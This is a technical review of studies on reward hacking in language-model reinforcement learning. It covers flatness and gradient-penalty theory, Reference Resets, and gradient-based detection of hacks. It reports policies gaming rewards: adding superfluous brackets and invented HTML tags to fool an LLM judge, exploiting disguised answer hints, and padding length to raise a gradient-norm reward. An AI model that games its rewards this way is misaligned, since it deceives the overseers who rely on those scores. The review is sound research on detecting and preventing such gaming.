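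Their Proposition 3.3 gives a value for $\rho$. It assumes that the proxy is *smooth*, meaning that its slope with respect to the response changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. If the reward falls by at most $\Delta$ when the responses shift by up to $D$, the proxy's slope at the mean response is at most

$$G=\frac{\Delta}{D}+\frac{M D}{2}+M\,\mathbb E\|Z\|.$$

A reward that loses at most $\Delta$ over a distance $D$ has an average slope of at most $\Delta/D$ over that distance. The slope may be steeper at the centre than further out, and the term $MD/2$ allows for this. The last term is needed because flatness concerns the reward averaged over the policy's noise, while a sharp pair concerns the scores of individual responses.

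Away from the mean response, the slope can grow by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Within a radius of

$$r=\frac1M\Big(\frac K\delta-G\Big)$$

it therefore stays below $K/\delta$, which is too gentle for a sharp pair. A sharp pair must include at least one response from outside this radius, so $P_{\text{sharp}}\le 2\Pr(\|Z\|>r)$.

Suppose a one-dimensional response has noise of standard deviation 0.1, and let $M=10$, $D=0.1$, $K=2$ and $\delta=0.5$. If the drop $\Delta$ is 0.01, then $G$ is about 1.4 and $r$ is 0.26, or 2.6 standard deviations, so at most 1.9% of pairs are sharp. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, the limit rises to 5.5%, so a flatter reward gives a better guarantee, as the argument requires.

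### How far the guarantee reaches

The proposition depends on $D$, the size of the shifts the reward can tolerate, but the proofs do not establish how large $D$ is. Lee and Yoon show that a parameter move of length $\mathcal E$ shifts the response by at most about $\|B\|\,\mathcal E$, where $\|B\|$ is the largest factor by which $B$ stretches any vector. From this they conclude that the reward tolerates *every* shift of that length. This does not follow, because some of those shifts may require much larger parameter moves.

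Suppose the response has two coordinates, and $B$ multiplies parameter moves by 10 along the first and by 0.1 along the second. With $\mathcal E=0.1$, moves inside the flat ball shift the response by up to 1 along the first coordinate but only 0.01 along the second. Suppose the reward also falls by 100 times the square of the shift along the second coordinate. No move inside the ball lowers the reward by more than 0.01, so the maximum counts as flat. But a shift of 0.5 along the second coordinate, well within the supposed radius of 1, lowers the reward by 25.

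Flatness guarantees a radius of about $\sigma_{\min}\mathcal E$, where $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of $B$, is the stretch factor in the direction that the parameters control least (0.01 in the example). Ackermann and colleagues give only an upper limit on $D$, of about $\|B\|\,\mathcal E$. Since $G$ contains $\Delta/D$, this does not put an upper limit on $G$.

They do assume, as Lee and Yoon do not, that $B$ has full row rank, which means the parameters can move the mean response in every direction. This makes $\sigma_{\min}$ greater than zero, so for small $\mathcal E$ one can repair the proposition by setting $D = \sigma_{\min}\mathcal E$. But if there is any direction in which the parameters can barely move the mean response, the repaired guarantee is very weak.

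The same assumption also allows a shorter proof. Write $\bar R(\mu)$ for the proxy reward averaged over the noise around a mean response $\mu$. By the chain rule, the policy gradient for one prompt is $B^{\top}\nabla\bar R$, and therefore

$$\|\nabla\bar R\|\le\frac{\|\nabla J\|}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

This can replace the first two terms of $G$, and it uses the quantity that the penalty reduces. It also reveals a gap in the case for flat maxima. At an exact maximum for one prompt, $\nabla J$ is zero, so $G$ shrinks to $M\,\mathbb E\|Z\|$ whether the maximum is sharp or flat. In the numerical example, the limit on sharp pairs becomes 0.3% in both cases. Sharp and flat maxima differ in how quickly the slope changes around them, but the proposition uses a single value of $M$ for the whole proxy. It therefore supports keeping the gradient small during training more than it supports preferring a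 flat maximum to a sharp one.

Both versions treat one prompt at a time, but training uses the gradient averaged over many prompts. That average can be small because large gradients for different prompts cancel.

### What a sharp pair costs

The last step assumes that the true reward is *Lipschitz*, meaning that two responses a distance $d$ apart differ in true reward by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. If two responses within $\delta$ of each other differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, and $K>L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about the difference, because their true rewards differ by at most $L\delta$.

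The Bradley–Terry model converts this error into a loss. Let $p$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers the first response and $q$ the probability that the proxy implies. For a sharp pair, $p$ lies between $1-\sigma(L\delta)$ and $\sigma(L\delta)$, while $q$ lies below $1-\sigma(K)$ or above $\sigma(K)$. The two probabilities are at least $\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)$ apart. The proxy's *excess loss* on a pair, meaning its expected loss minus that of the true reward, is the KL divergence between the two preference distributions, and Pinsker's inequality puts this at $2(p-q)^2$ or more. Averaging over all pairs gives Proposition 3.4:

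$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\tilde R)-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}(R^*)\;\ge\;2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P_{\text{sharp}}.$$

Suppose $K=2$, $L\delta=0.2$ and 10% of pairs are sharp. Annotators would prefer the better response in a sharp pair at most 55% of the time, but the proxy implies that they would prefer one of the two at least 88% of the time. The difference is 0.331, and $2\times0.331^2\times0.1$ is about 0.022. For comparison, a proxy that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

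Pinsker's inequality is loose when the proxy is badly wrong. The table compares the proposition's bound with the smallest possible excess loss, keeping $L\delta=0.2$ and 10% sharp pairs.

| Gap in proxy reward, $K$ | Bound from Proposition 3.4 | Smallest possible excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.381 |

The bound levels off near 0.04, while the actual minimum keeps growing with $K$. Large false peaks are therefore considerably worse than the proposition implies, which strengthens the case for avoiding them.

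### Accurate proxies have few sharp pairs, but the converse fails

Proposition 3.3 sets an upper limit on the share of sharp pairs, and Proposition 3.4 sets a lower limit on the loss that a given share causes. Together they set no upper limit on the loss. If flatness reduces $P_{\text{sharp}}$ to zero, Proposition 3.4 implies only that the excess loss is at least zero, which is true of every proxy. Having few sharp pairs is necessary for a proxy to be accurate, but it does not limit how inaccurate the proxy can be.

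An extreme example is the proxy $\tilde R=-R^*$, which ranks every pair backwards. It is as smooth as the true reward, but its excess loss is 1.52 on a pair whose true rewards differ by 2. Length bias is a more realistic example. If a reward model adds 0.01 for each extra word, two responses that differ by one word get almost the same bonus, and the bonus creates no sharp pairs. A policy can still gain 3 points by adding 300 words of padding.

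Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the loss from overly sharp maxima. They warn that if a proxy has flat but wrong regions, a low gradient norm could also mislead anyone monitoring the run. They did not see this problem in their experiments and know of no proxy that has it, but it does not seem a remote possibility. For example, a length bonus that levelled off at 500 words could produce a flat, wrong maximum.

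The Bradley–Terry loss also does not reflect some hacks at all, because it depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a judge adds 5 points to any response that contains a certain phrase. While the policy uses the phrase in half its responses, many pairs contain one response with the bonus and one without, and the excess loss is large. Once the policy uses the phrase every time, the hack is complete, but the bonus cancels in every pair and this excess loss disappears. The proxy then ranks pairs of the policy's own responses as accurately as it would without the bonus, so the excess loss is most informative while a hack is spreading.

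### The distance between two texts

The definition of a sharp pair, the smoothness of the proxy and the Lipschitz condition on the true reward all depend on a measure of how far apart two outputs are, and there is no agreed measure for the token sequences that language models write. Ackermann and colleagues reply that trainers can apply the penalty whether or not the theory covers language models. They suggest measuring distance in a representation that captures meaning, such as the internal activations of the model being trained.

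If distance is based on meaning, the theory fits hacks that exploit a judge's sensitivity to formatting, but it fits mathematics less well. "The answer is 42" and "The answer is 43" are close in wording and probably in many representations of meaning, but one may be right and the other wrong. The true reward then jumps from 1 to 0 over a short distance, so a verifier's score is correct to jump as well.

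Proposition 3.4 is vacuous in such a case. If a right and a wrong answer lie within $\delta$ of each other, $L\delta$ must be at least 1, and the proposition then requires $K$ to be greater than 1. Rewards from a verifier that returns 0 or 1 differ by at most 1, so no pair counts as sharp. To avoid this, the distance would have to ignore formatting but place every correct answer far from every incorrect one. Building such a distance would require knowing which answers are correct, which is what the verifier gets wrong. Ackermann and colleagues concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may be discontinuous, since one could argue that only a unique answer in a specific format deserves any reward.

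In the same example, Proposition 3.3 would cover only a policy that was already concentrated almost entirely on one answer. Suppose the two answers are 0.01 apart and a smooth curve between 0 and 1 joins their scores. The slope must be zero at both ends, because the score cannot go below 0 or above 1, and this requires $M$ to be at least 40,000. The proposition requires $K/\delta$ to exceed $M\,\mathbb E\|Z\|$. For pairs 0.01 apart, $K/\delta$ is at most 100, so the average size of the policy's noise, $\mathbb E\|Z\|$, must be less than 0.0025, a quarter of the distance between the two answers.

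Lee and Yoon ran two small tests with discrete actions, a pole-balancing task with two possible actions and a lunar-landing task with four. Adding noise lowered PPO's score from 500 to 464 on the first task and from 200 to 175 on the second, while the SAM version scored 481 and 188 with noise. They added the noise to the continuous scores that the network computes before choosing an action, so these tests did not need a distance between actions. The October 2026 paper *Flat-RLVR*, which applies SAM to language models, cites Lee and Yoon's result as a reason to expect benefits but calls it "nontrivial to identify" how such training steers a language model's behaviour.

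Image generation fits the theory better than text generation does, because small changes to pixel values are well defined. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that flattening the reward with respect to both the image and the model's parameters reduced reward hacking most effectively. This supports the general idea for images, where its assumptions are plausible, but does not provide the measure of distance between texts that the theory still lacks.

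### The same policy with a different gradient norm

Flatness also depends on which weights a network uses to compute a function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, studied networks where multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. They proved that this rescaling changes the gradient and can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Any flat minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has a sharp counterpart that computes the same function.

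Transformers have similar symmetries. Each attention layer uses the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Suppose the gradient with respect to each matrix has length 1, so the two contribute 2 to the squared gradient norm. Multiplying the query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 changes neither their product nor the policy's responses. But the gradient lengths become 0.1 and 10, and the contribution rises to about 100. Training could later cut this part of the penalty by 98% by undoing the rescaling, with no effect on reward hacking.

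The Jacobian in Proposition 3.3 partly corrects for this. Multiplying every parameter by 10 makes the flat region ten times as wide but also makes the response a tenth as sensitive to each parameter, so the guaranteed radius $\sigma_{\min}\mathcal E$ stays the same. The penalty uses the raw gradient norm and has no such correction. The problem may be modest within a single run, because all the policies come from the same initial network and, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the relative sizes of its layers probably change little. Comparing gradient norms between different models is riskier.

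Dinh and colleagues raise the same difficulty about inputs. Rescaling the inputs to a prediction function changes its slope without changing its predictions. A reward model takes a response as input, so its smoothness depends on how we represent that response. Representing responses with one model's hidden activations rather than another's could change which pairs count as sharp.

### The dispute over flat minima

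The intuition behind the penalty comes from supervised learning, where many researchers think that models at flat minima generalise better, meaning they perform better on data outside the training set. Ackermann and colleagues cite this view as background, but their own claim is about the accuracy of the reward. The evidence that flat minima improve generalisation has become less favourable since the idea became popular.

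One response to Dinh and colleagues was *adaptive sharpness*, which scales each disturbance to the size of the weight it affects, so that rescaling layers no longer changes the result. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper models always have higher error, 0 if there is no relation and $-1$ if sharper models always have lower error.

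Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, flatter models did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images. The flatter models had mostly trained at higher learning rates, which can damage the general features a model learned before fine-tuning. Policies could face the same trade-off, because they also start from pretrained models and gradient regularisation worked best at a higher learning rate than the other methods.

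The test closest to reward hacking used 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in random seed and did about equally well on ordinary test data. On examples designed to catch models that rely on shared words as a shortcut, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between these error rates and sharpness was no higher than 0.04, so flatness did not distinguish models that had learned the shortcut from those that had not.

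Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model whose sharpness they could calculate exactly. One version of adaptive sharpness favoured solutions with few nonzero coefficients, while another favoured solutions with evenly sized coefficients. Which version predicts good performance depends on which kind the true solution is. They conclude that researchers should avoid blanket statements such as "flatter minima generalize better". *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the rescaling problem as a significant reason to doubt flatness as a predictor, and calls for measures that do not depend on the parametrisation.

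These results remove one reason for assuming in advance that flat optima are trustworthy. They do not refute Propositions 3.3 and 3.4, which are not about test error. They also compare finished models, whereas SAM and gradient penalties change the course of training. Both methods have improved image classifiers, and a training method can help even if the quantity it penalises poorly predicts which finished model is better.

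A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* objects more directly, arguing that reward hacking is not a natural category for the model or the reward function, so there is little reason to expect hacks to be more sensitive to parameter changes than honest solutions. A verifier may accept many variations of a crude exploit, whereas one wrong step can make a long proof fail. The Lipschitz assumption excludes such cases by requiring the true reward to change gradually. This adds information about correctness that comes from neither the policy nor the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that, without such information, no method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Whether the assumption holds closely enough for real proxies is an empirical question, and the commenter suggests measuring how the reward varies around hacked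 solutions. Ackermann and colleagues took related measurements during training and found that the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss fell together in one summarisation run.

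## What the gradient norm does during training, and why resetting the reference model helps

If the theory applies to language models, a falling gradient norm should go with a flatter reward and a more accurate proxy. Ackermann and colleagues looked for this pattern in policies that summarise Reddit posts. Instead of human annotators, they used Skywork-Reward, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, to label the better summary in 278,496 pairs. They then trained a smaller reward model on those labels to serve as the proxy. Because the gold model can score any summary, they could use it to check the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current summaries at any point in training.

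### Three measurements in a summarisation run

Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B using GRPO with Reference Resets, which means that every fixed number of steps they replaced the reference model of the KL penalty with the current policy. They recorded the gradient norm and two other quantities. To estimate sharpness, they added 32 random disturbances $\epsilon_i$ to the parameters of each saved checkpoint and took the largest drop in proxy reward:

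$$S(\phi)=\max_{i\le 32}\big[J(\phi)-J(\phi+\epsilon_i)\big].$$

To estimate accuracy, they sampled pairs of summaries from the current policy, labelled them with the gold model and computed the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss.

After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward climbed quickly. The norm fell mostly after the reward had levelled off, and the sharpness and the loss fell with it. Stopping a run as soon as the reward levelled off would therefore have prevented most of the fall in the norm.

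These curves come from one run, in which everything changes with time. In a second experiment, Ackermann and colleagues varied the cause directly by training Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the same task with explicit gradient penalties of different strengths. They measured the loss on 4,096 pairs. Stronger penalties gave lower losses, and a strong enough penalty pushed the loss below its value at the start of training. They never saw this with a KL penalty or with Reference Resets.

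### What else could lower the norm and the loss

Proposition 3.4 concerns the proxy's excess loss over the true reward, but the experiment measures total loss, which also includes uncertainty that no reward model could remove. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a perfect proxy has a loss of 0.69 on pairs of equally good summaries and 0.37 on pairs whose true rewards differ by 2. The total loss could therefore fall by 0.32 just because the policy's summaries began to vary more in quality, while the excess loss stayed at zero. The gold model serves as the true reward in this experiment, so subtracting its loss from the proxy's would give the excess loss.

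A fall in the excess loss would not prove that the proxy ranks summaries better. Suppose a proxy ranks only half the pairs correctly but always scores one summary 3 points above the other. Its loss is 0.05 on the pairs it gets right and 3.05 on the rest, an average of 1.55. If the policy's summaries become more alike and the gaps shrink to 1 point, the average drops to 0.81, although the proxy still gets half the pairs wrong. Smaller gaps also mean smaller advantages, which shrink the policy gradient. A policy that writes less varied summaries could thus lower both the norm and the loss. The share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly would be a useful check, because it does not depend on the size of the gaps.

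This explanation fits the strongly penalised run less well. As the gaps shrink to zero, the loss approaches 0.69, and a useful reward model normally starts below that. Smaller gaps alone would tend to raise the loss, unless the reward model was overconfident to begin with. This run is therefore better evidence for the theory than the three curves are.

The sharpness estimate has two weaknesses. First, a flat maximum must be flat in every direction in parameter space, including the worst, but 32 random disturbances hardly test the steepest slope. In a space of a billion dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/32,000 of its length along the gradient. Second, each value of $J$ is an average over sampled responses, so it is noisy. Even if the true $J$ were perfectly flat, the largest of 32 values would be about two standard errors above their mean. This standard error shrinks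 as the responses' rewards become more alike.

The KL penalty may account for the spikes. Ackermann and colleagues include it in the training loss, so the gradient of that loss is $\nabla J-\beta\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, up to sign. Late in a period between resets, the two terms nearly cancel. A reset makes the reference model identical to the policy, which sets $\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to zero and leaves only $\nabla J$. If the recorded norm includes the KL term, it will jump at that moment even though neither the policy nor the reward has changed, and it will fall as the terms begin to cancel again. The sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss contain no KL term, so their decline needs a different explanation.

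### A rising norm when a policy hacks a judge

The opposite pattern appeared when a language model served as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scoring each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the policy learned to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while true accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm began to rise at about the time this hacking started.

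Trainers can compute the gradient norm without knowing the true reward, and a rise can indicate reward hacking, but the norm also rises for other reasons. Evenly split groups add most to the gradient and unanimous ones add nothing, so the gradient grows as a successful trick spreads and disappears once every response uses it. A genuine new skill has the same effect. In the summarisation run, the norm spiked at the start of every period, when the policy was learning fastest. A rising norm is therefore a reason to inspect some responses, but a low norm may only mean that a hack has finished spreading.

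### Reference Resets

Reference Resets come from ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA project that trained a reasoning model for much longer than usual. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. They report that as the policy moved away from its reference, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates became smaller. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy removed the accumulated penalty and let training continue.

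*Scaling Up RL* reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Towards the end of the first stage, for example, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training resumed with the same settings and validation scores improved again. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages, and many later resets coincided with new data, a changed reward or more responses per prompt. We therefore cannot credit the recovery to the new reference alone.

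Ackermann and colleagues instead reset on a fixed schedule, usually every 200 steps, and keep training in each period after the reward levels off. They argue that this allows time for the implicit gradient penalty of ordinary training to take effect.

### Why $k$ rounds at $\beta$ should match one run at $\beta/k$

If the only effect of resets were to weaken the KL penalty, trainers could simply choose a smaller $\beta$. The two options have the same ideal result. For a single prompt, define

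$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\tilde R$ and substituting it into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence on the right is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

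Now start from the initial policy $\pi_0$ and train to the optimum, which is $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. Make $\pi_1$ the new reference and train to the optimum again. The result is $\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{\tilde R/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2\tilde R/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0\,e^{k\tilde R/\beta}=\pi_0\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R}{\beta/k}\right),$$

which is the optimum of a single run with strength $\beta/k$. At $\beta=0.3$, a response that scores 0.3 above another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it in each round. After five rounds the factor is 148, the same as in one run at $\beta=0.06$.

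Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were roughly equal, as the derivation predicts. (Six rounds of 200 steps correspond to $\beta=0.05$ rather than 0.06, so the match is approximate.) But the gold reward was considerably higher with resets. The derivation cannot explain this gap, because two policies with the same distribution over responses would also have the same gold reward. The runs must have reached different policies with similar proxy rewards.

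### Win rates with and without resets

The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the reference summary. Ackermann and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for GRPO with and without resets. They also tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Policy | GRPO | GRPO with resets | DPO | DPO with resets |
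|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resetting the reference model raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points on three models and made no real difference on the fourth, where the ordinary KL penalty already worked well. With resets, Pythia 1B outperformed a model nearly three times its size trained without them.

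Resetting the reference model helped DPO little or not at all. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no reward model, and so no sharp peaks in the reward that flatness would help it avoid. Another possible explanation is that DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while GRPO trains on responses that the current policy generates. A reset could help GRPO by changing the responses it later trains on, which it can't do for DPO.

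### Do resets work through flatness?

In another experiment on Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference model but lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, so that each round had the same ideal optimum as with resets. This schedule did better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as resets. So part of the benefit comes from relaxing the penalty, and the rest depends on which policy serves as the reference. They attribute the remaining benefit to resets keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. This explanation depends on distance from a recent policy and would hold whether or not the region was flat.

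The other experiment varied the number of steps between resets while keeping the total at 1,500. Longer rounds generally gave a better gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy, though rounds of 400 steps were too resource-intensive for regular use. The flatness account predicts this, because the gradient norm keeps falling after the reward levels off. But longer rounds also bring the policy closer to the optimum of each round, which could help for other reasons.

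Some other evidence counts against flatness as the main cause. At the same Bradley–Terry loss, runs with resets reached a higher gold reward than runs without them, so something other than this measure of the proxy's accuracy must contribute. The implicit penalty also looks too weak, because the earlier estimate for plain gradient descent puts it hundreds of times below the explicit penalty in the mathematics runs. If resets were an indirect form of gradient regularisation, the explicit form should capture most of their benefit. But in the earlier tests of implementation choices, the standard explicit penalty took Pythia 1B to 58.4% at best on this task, compared with 78.1% for resets. The gap is large, though those runs were not designed as a comparison with resets and may have differed in length.

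Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They define a policy's *coverage* of a prompt by the probability that it produces one of the best responses. Policy-gradient training can reduce that probability to almost zero while the average reward rises, because the policy first concentrates on responses that are good but not the best. They prove that this can happen even with exact gradients, any strength of KL penalty, and an initial policy that covers the best response well. Training then stalls for a number of steps that grows exponentially as the allowed gap to the best possible reward shrinks.

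Resets avoid the stall by allowing a strong penalty. With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty lets coverage collapse. With resets, each round only has to make a small, easy improvement, and these accumulate as in the derivation above. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the initial model to produce a best response. This condition is also consistent with the benefit of longer rounds, which can get closer to the optimum.

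Their theory assumes that training uses the true reward, so it explains why resets raise the reward being optimised. It does not directly explain a higher gold reward at an equal proxy reward. It could do so only if the responses lost in the collapse score higher than those that remain under the gold model, but not under the proxy.

The theory also shows that a small gradient norm can be misleading, because a bad policy can have one as well as a good policy. In a minimal example, a policy chooses a response with reward 1 with probability $p$, and otherwise chooses one with reward 0.5. With one adjustable score per response, the gradient norm is $0.71\,p(1-p)$. It is 0.0007 both at $p=0.999$, where the policy is nearly perfect, and at $p=0.001$, where it almost never chooses the better response.

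 The norm cannot tell these two cases apart.

Ackermann and colleagues have toned down their claims. The February 2026 version of their paper was titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), and its abstract said resets implicitly use gradient regularisation to find flatter regions. The conference version has "Mitigates" in the title, and its abstract says only that resets find flatter regions where the reward is more accurate, though the main text still attributes the success of resets to implicit regularisation. The experiments support the weaker wording. Comparing the sharpness of the reset run and the scheduled-$\beta$ run at equal proxy reward would test the implicit regularisation explanation more directly.

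### Hacked and honest responses have different gradients

Two other studies from 2026 examine the gradient of a single response's log-probability, $\nabla\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$, instead of the policy gradient. The policy gradient is an average of these vectors weighted by their advantages, so it can be small even when the individual vectors are large. Neither study tests gradient regularisation, but both help show what one can learn about a response from the size of its gradient.

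Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients to detect hacks that don't show in the written reasoning. In their mathematics and code tasks, each prompt contained a disguised hint, such as the correct answer given as a problem number. They counted a response as hacked if it was correct with the true hint but wrong with a false one. In a third task, multiple-choice logic questions, the hack was to guess the right option with faulty reasoning.

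The method computes each response's gradient with respect to small sets of parameters added at five layers, compresses it to 1,024 numbers and scales the result to length 1. A clustering algorithm sorts these fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group is hacked. On the code and logic tasks, the method's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed hacks and false alarms, was around 80%. The best competing method, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model can already answer, scored around 60%. On mathematics, the fingerprint method scored 77% at step 5 but only 16% at step 20, when over 90% of responses were hacked and the two clusters no longer matched the hacked and non-hacked responses.

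The fingerprints also helped Wang and colleagues reduce hacking. They stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled new responses, discarded those that looked hacked and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy on mathematics rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose the responses at random. Continuing the original training reduced true accuracy to 5.7%.

Scaling each fingerprint to length 1 removes the gradient norm, so the method detects hacking in these tasks from the gradient's direction alone. Wang and colleagues also report the norms, which overlap heavily between hacked and honest responses. On mathematics, hacked responses averaged 0.23 and honest ones 0.24 at step 5, then 0.27 and 0.22 at step 10, with spreads of about 0.1. The higher average for hacked responses at step 10 is consistent with a flatness account, but the difference is too small to classify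 individual responses.

### Rewarding small gradients

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, go further and base the reward on the gradient norm. Their method, VIGOR, samples eight responses to each prompt and computes the gradient of each response's average negative log-probability per token. It ranks the responses by the norm of this gradient and gives them evenly spaced rewards, from $+1$ for the smallest norm to $-1$ for the largest. It needs no verifier or known correct answers.

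Averaging the gradient over tokens makes longer responses look better, because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel and the norm shrinks. The norm fell from about 180 for responses of 250 tokens to about 90 for responses of 1,000. Wen and colleagues therefore multiply the norm by the square root of the number of tokens, which makes it nearly constant across lengths.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on the problems in MATH without the solutions raised its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 67.1% when the reward came from the correct answers. Part of the gain may reflect learning to present answers properly, since the untrained 7B model scored well below the untrained 3B model on GSM8K. Ranking the responses in each group by gradient norm gives direct evidence that a small norm was a sign of correctness, though a modest one that weakened during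 training. At step 10 of training the 3B model, responses with the smallest norm in their group were correct 70.5% of the time and those with the largest 52.7%. At step 20 the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%.

The likely reason is that small gradients go with responses the model already finds probable, and a competent model's confident answers are more often right. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives the chosen one probability $p$, the gradient with respect to their scores has length $1.41(1-p)$, which is 0.71 at $p=0.5$ and 0.014 at $p=0.99$. On code, VIGOR did slightly worse than a reward based directly on the model's confidence. Wen and colleagues note that correctness in code often depends on discrete algorithmic choices.

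A policy can also hack a reward based on the gradient norm. When Wen and colleagues removed the length correction, the 3B model learned to write longer and longer responses, and its average accuracy in mathematics fell to 20.7%, compared with 48.3% before training. Even with the correction, the reward is higher for responses the policy already gives with confidence, which may be the hacked ones if the policy has learned to hack.

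## Controlled tests with learned reward models

A more accurate proxy is useful only if it leads to a better policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether gradient regularisation could replace the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday instructions, such as listing the seven most iconic locations in Colorado. Gradient regularisation gave the highest win rate at all three model sizes. Its lead was small for the two smaller models, and for the largest it came from a single run of each method.

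### From instructions to a trained policy

The experiment used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each went through the same steps.

1. Ackermann and colleagues trained the base model on AlpacaFarm's example answers, in one pass through the data. The result is the *supervised model*.
2. The supervised model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
3. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the better response in each pair.
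4. A copy of the supervised model learned to predict these choices and became the reward model. The 3B model learned from 43,008 pairs. The smaller models needed 86,016, because with fewer pairs their reward models were too inaccurate to be useful.
5. GRPO trained the policy against the reward model, for up to 1,000 steps at 1.5B and 500 at the other sizes.
6. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the policy's responses with the dataset's reference answers. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which it preferred the policy's response.

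GPT-4.1 Nano thus stands in for the true reward, and the reward model is a proxy learned from a sample of its choices.

Ackermann and colleagues ran step 5 with no penalty, with a KL penalty, with a KL penalty and Reference Resets, and with gradient regularisation alone. They did not test an ensemble of reward models. They tuned the strength of each penalty and used the win rate to decide when to stop each run.

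| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty gained nothing at 0.5B, about one point at 1.5B and 18 points at 3B. Gradient regularisation beat the next best method at these sizes by 1.1, 1.6 and 6.4 points respectively. The 1.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. Even with 2,000 test prompts, a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, before counting any variation between training runs.

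### Three repetitions at 1.5B

Ackermann and colleagues ran the 1.5B pipeline three times, with a new supervised model, new preference data, a new reward model and new tuning each time. The table gives the win rate and the training time on eight GH200 processors up to the stopping point. The means are calculated from their figures.

| Repetition | KL penalty | Reference Resets | Gradient regularisation |
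|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.1%, 29.9 min | 22.3%, 32.9 min | 28.3%, 22.1 min |
| Second | 27.6%, 41.1 min | 27.1%, 35.4 min | 29.2%, 8.5 min |
| Third | 38.5%, 19.8 min | 42.4%, 14.8 min | 40.2%, 17.3 min |
| Mean | 30.4%, 30.3 min | 30.6%, 27.7 min | 32.6%, 16.0 min |

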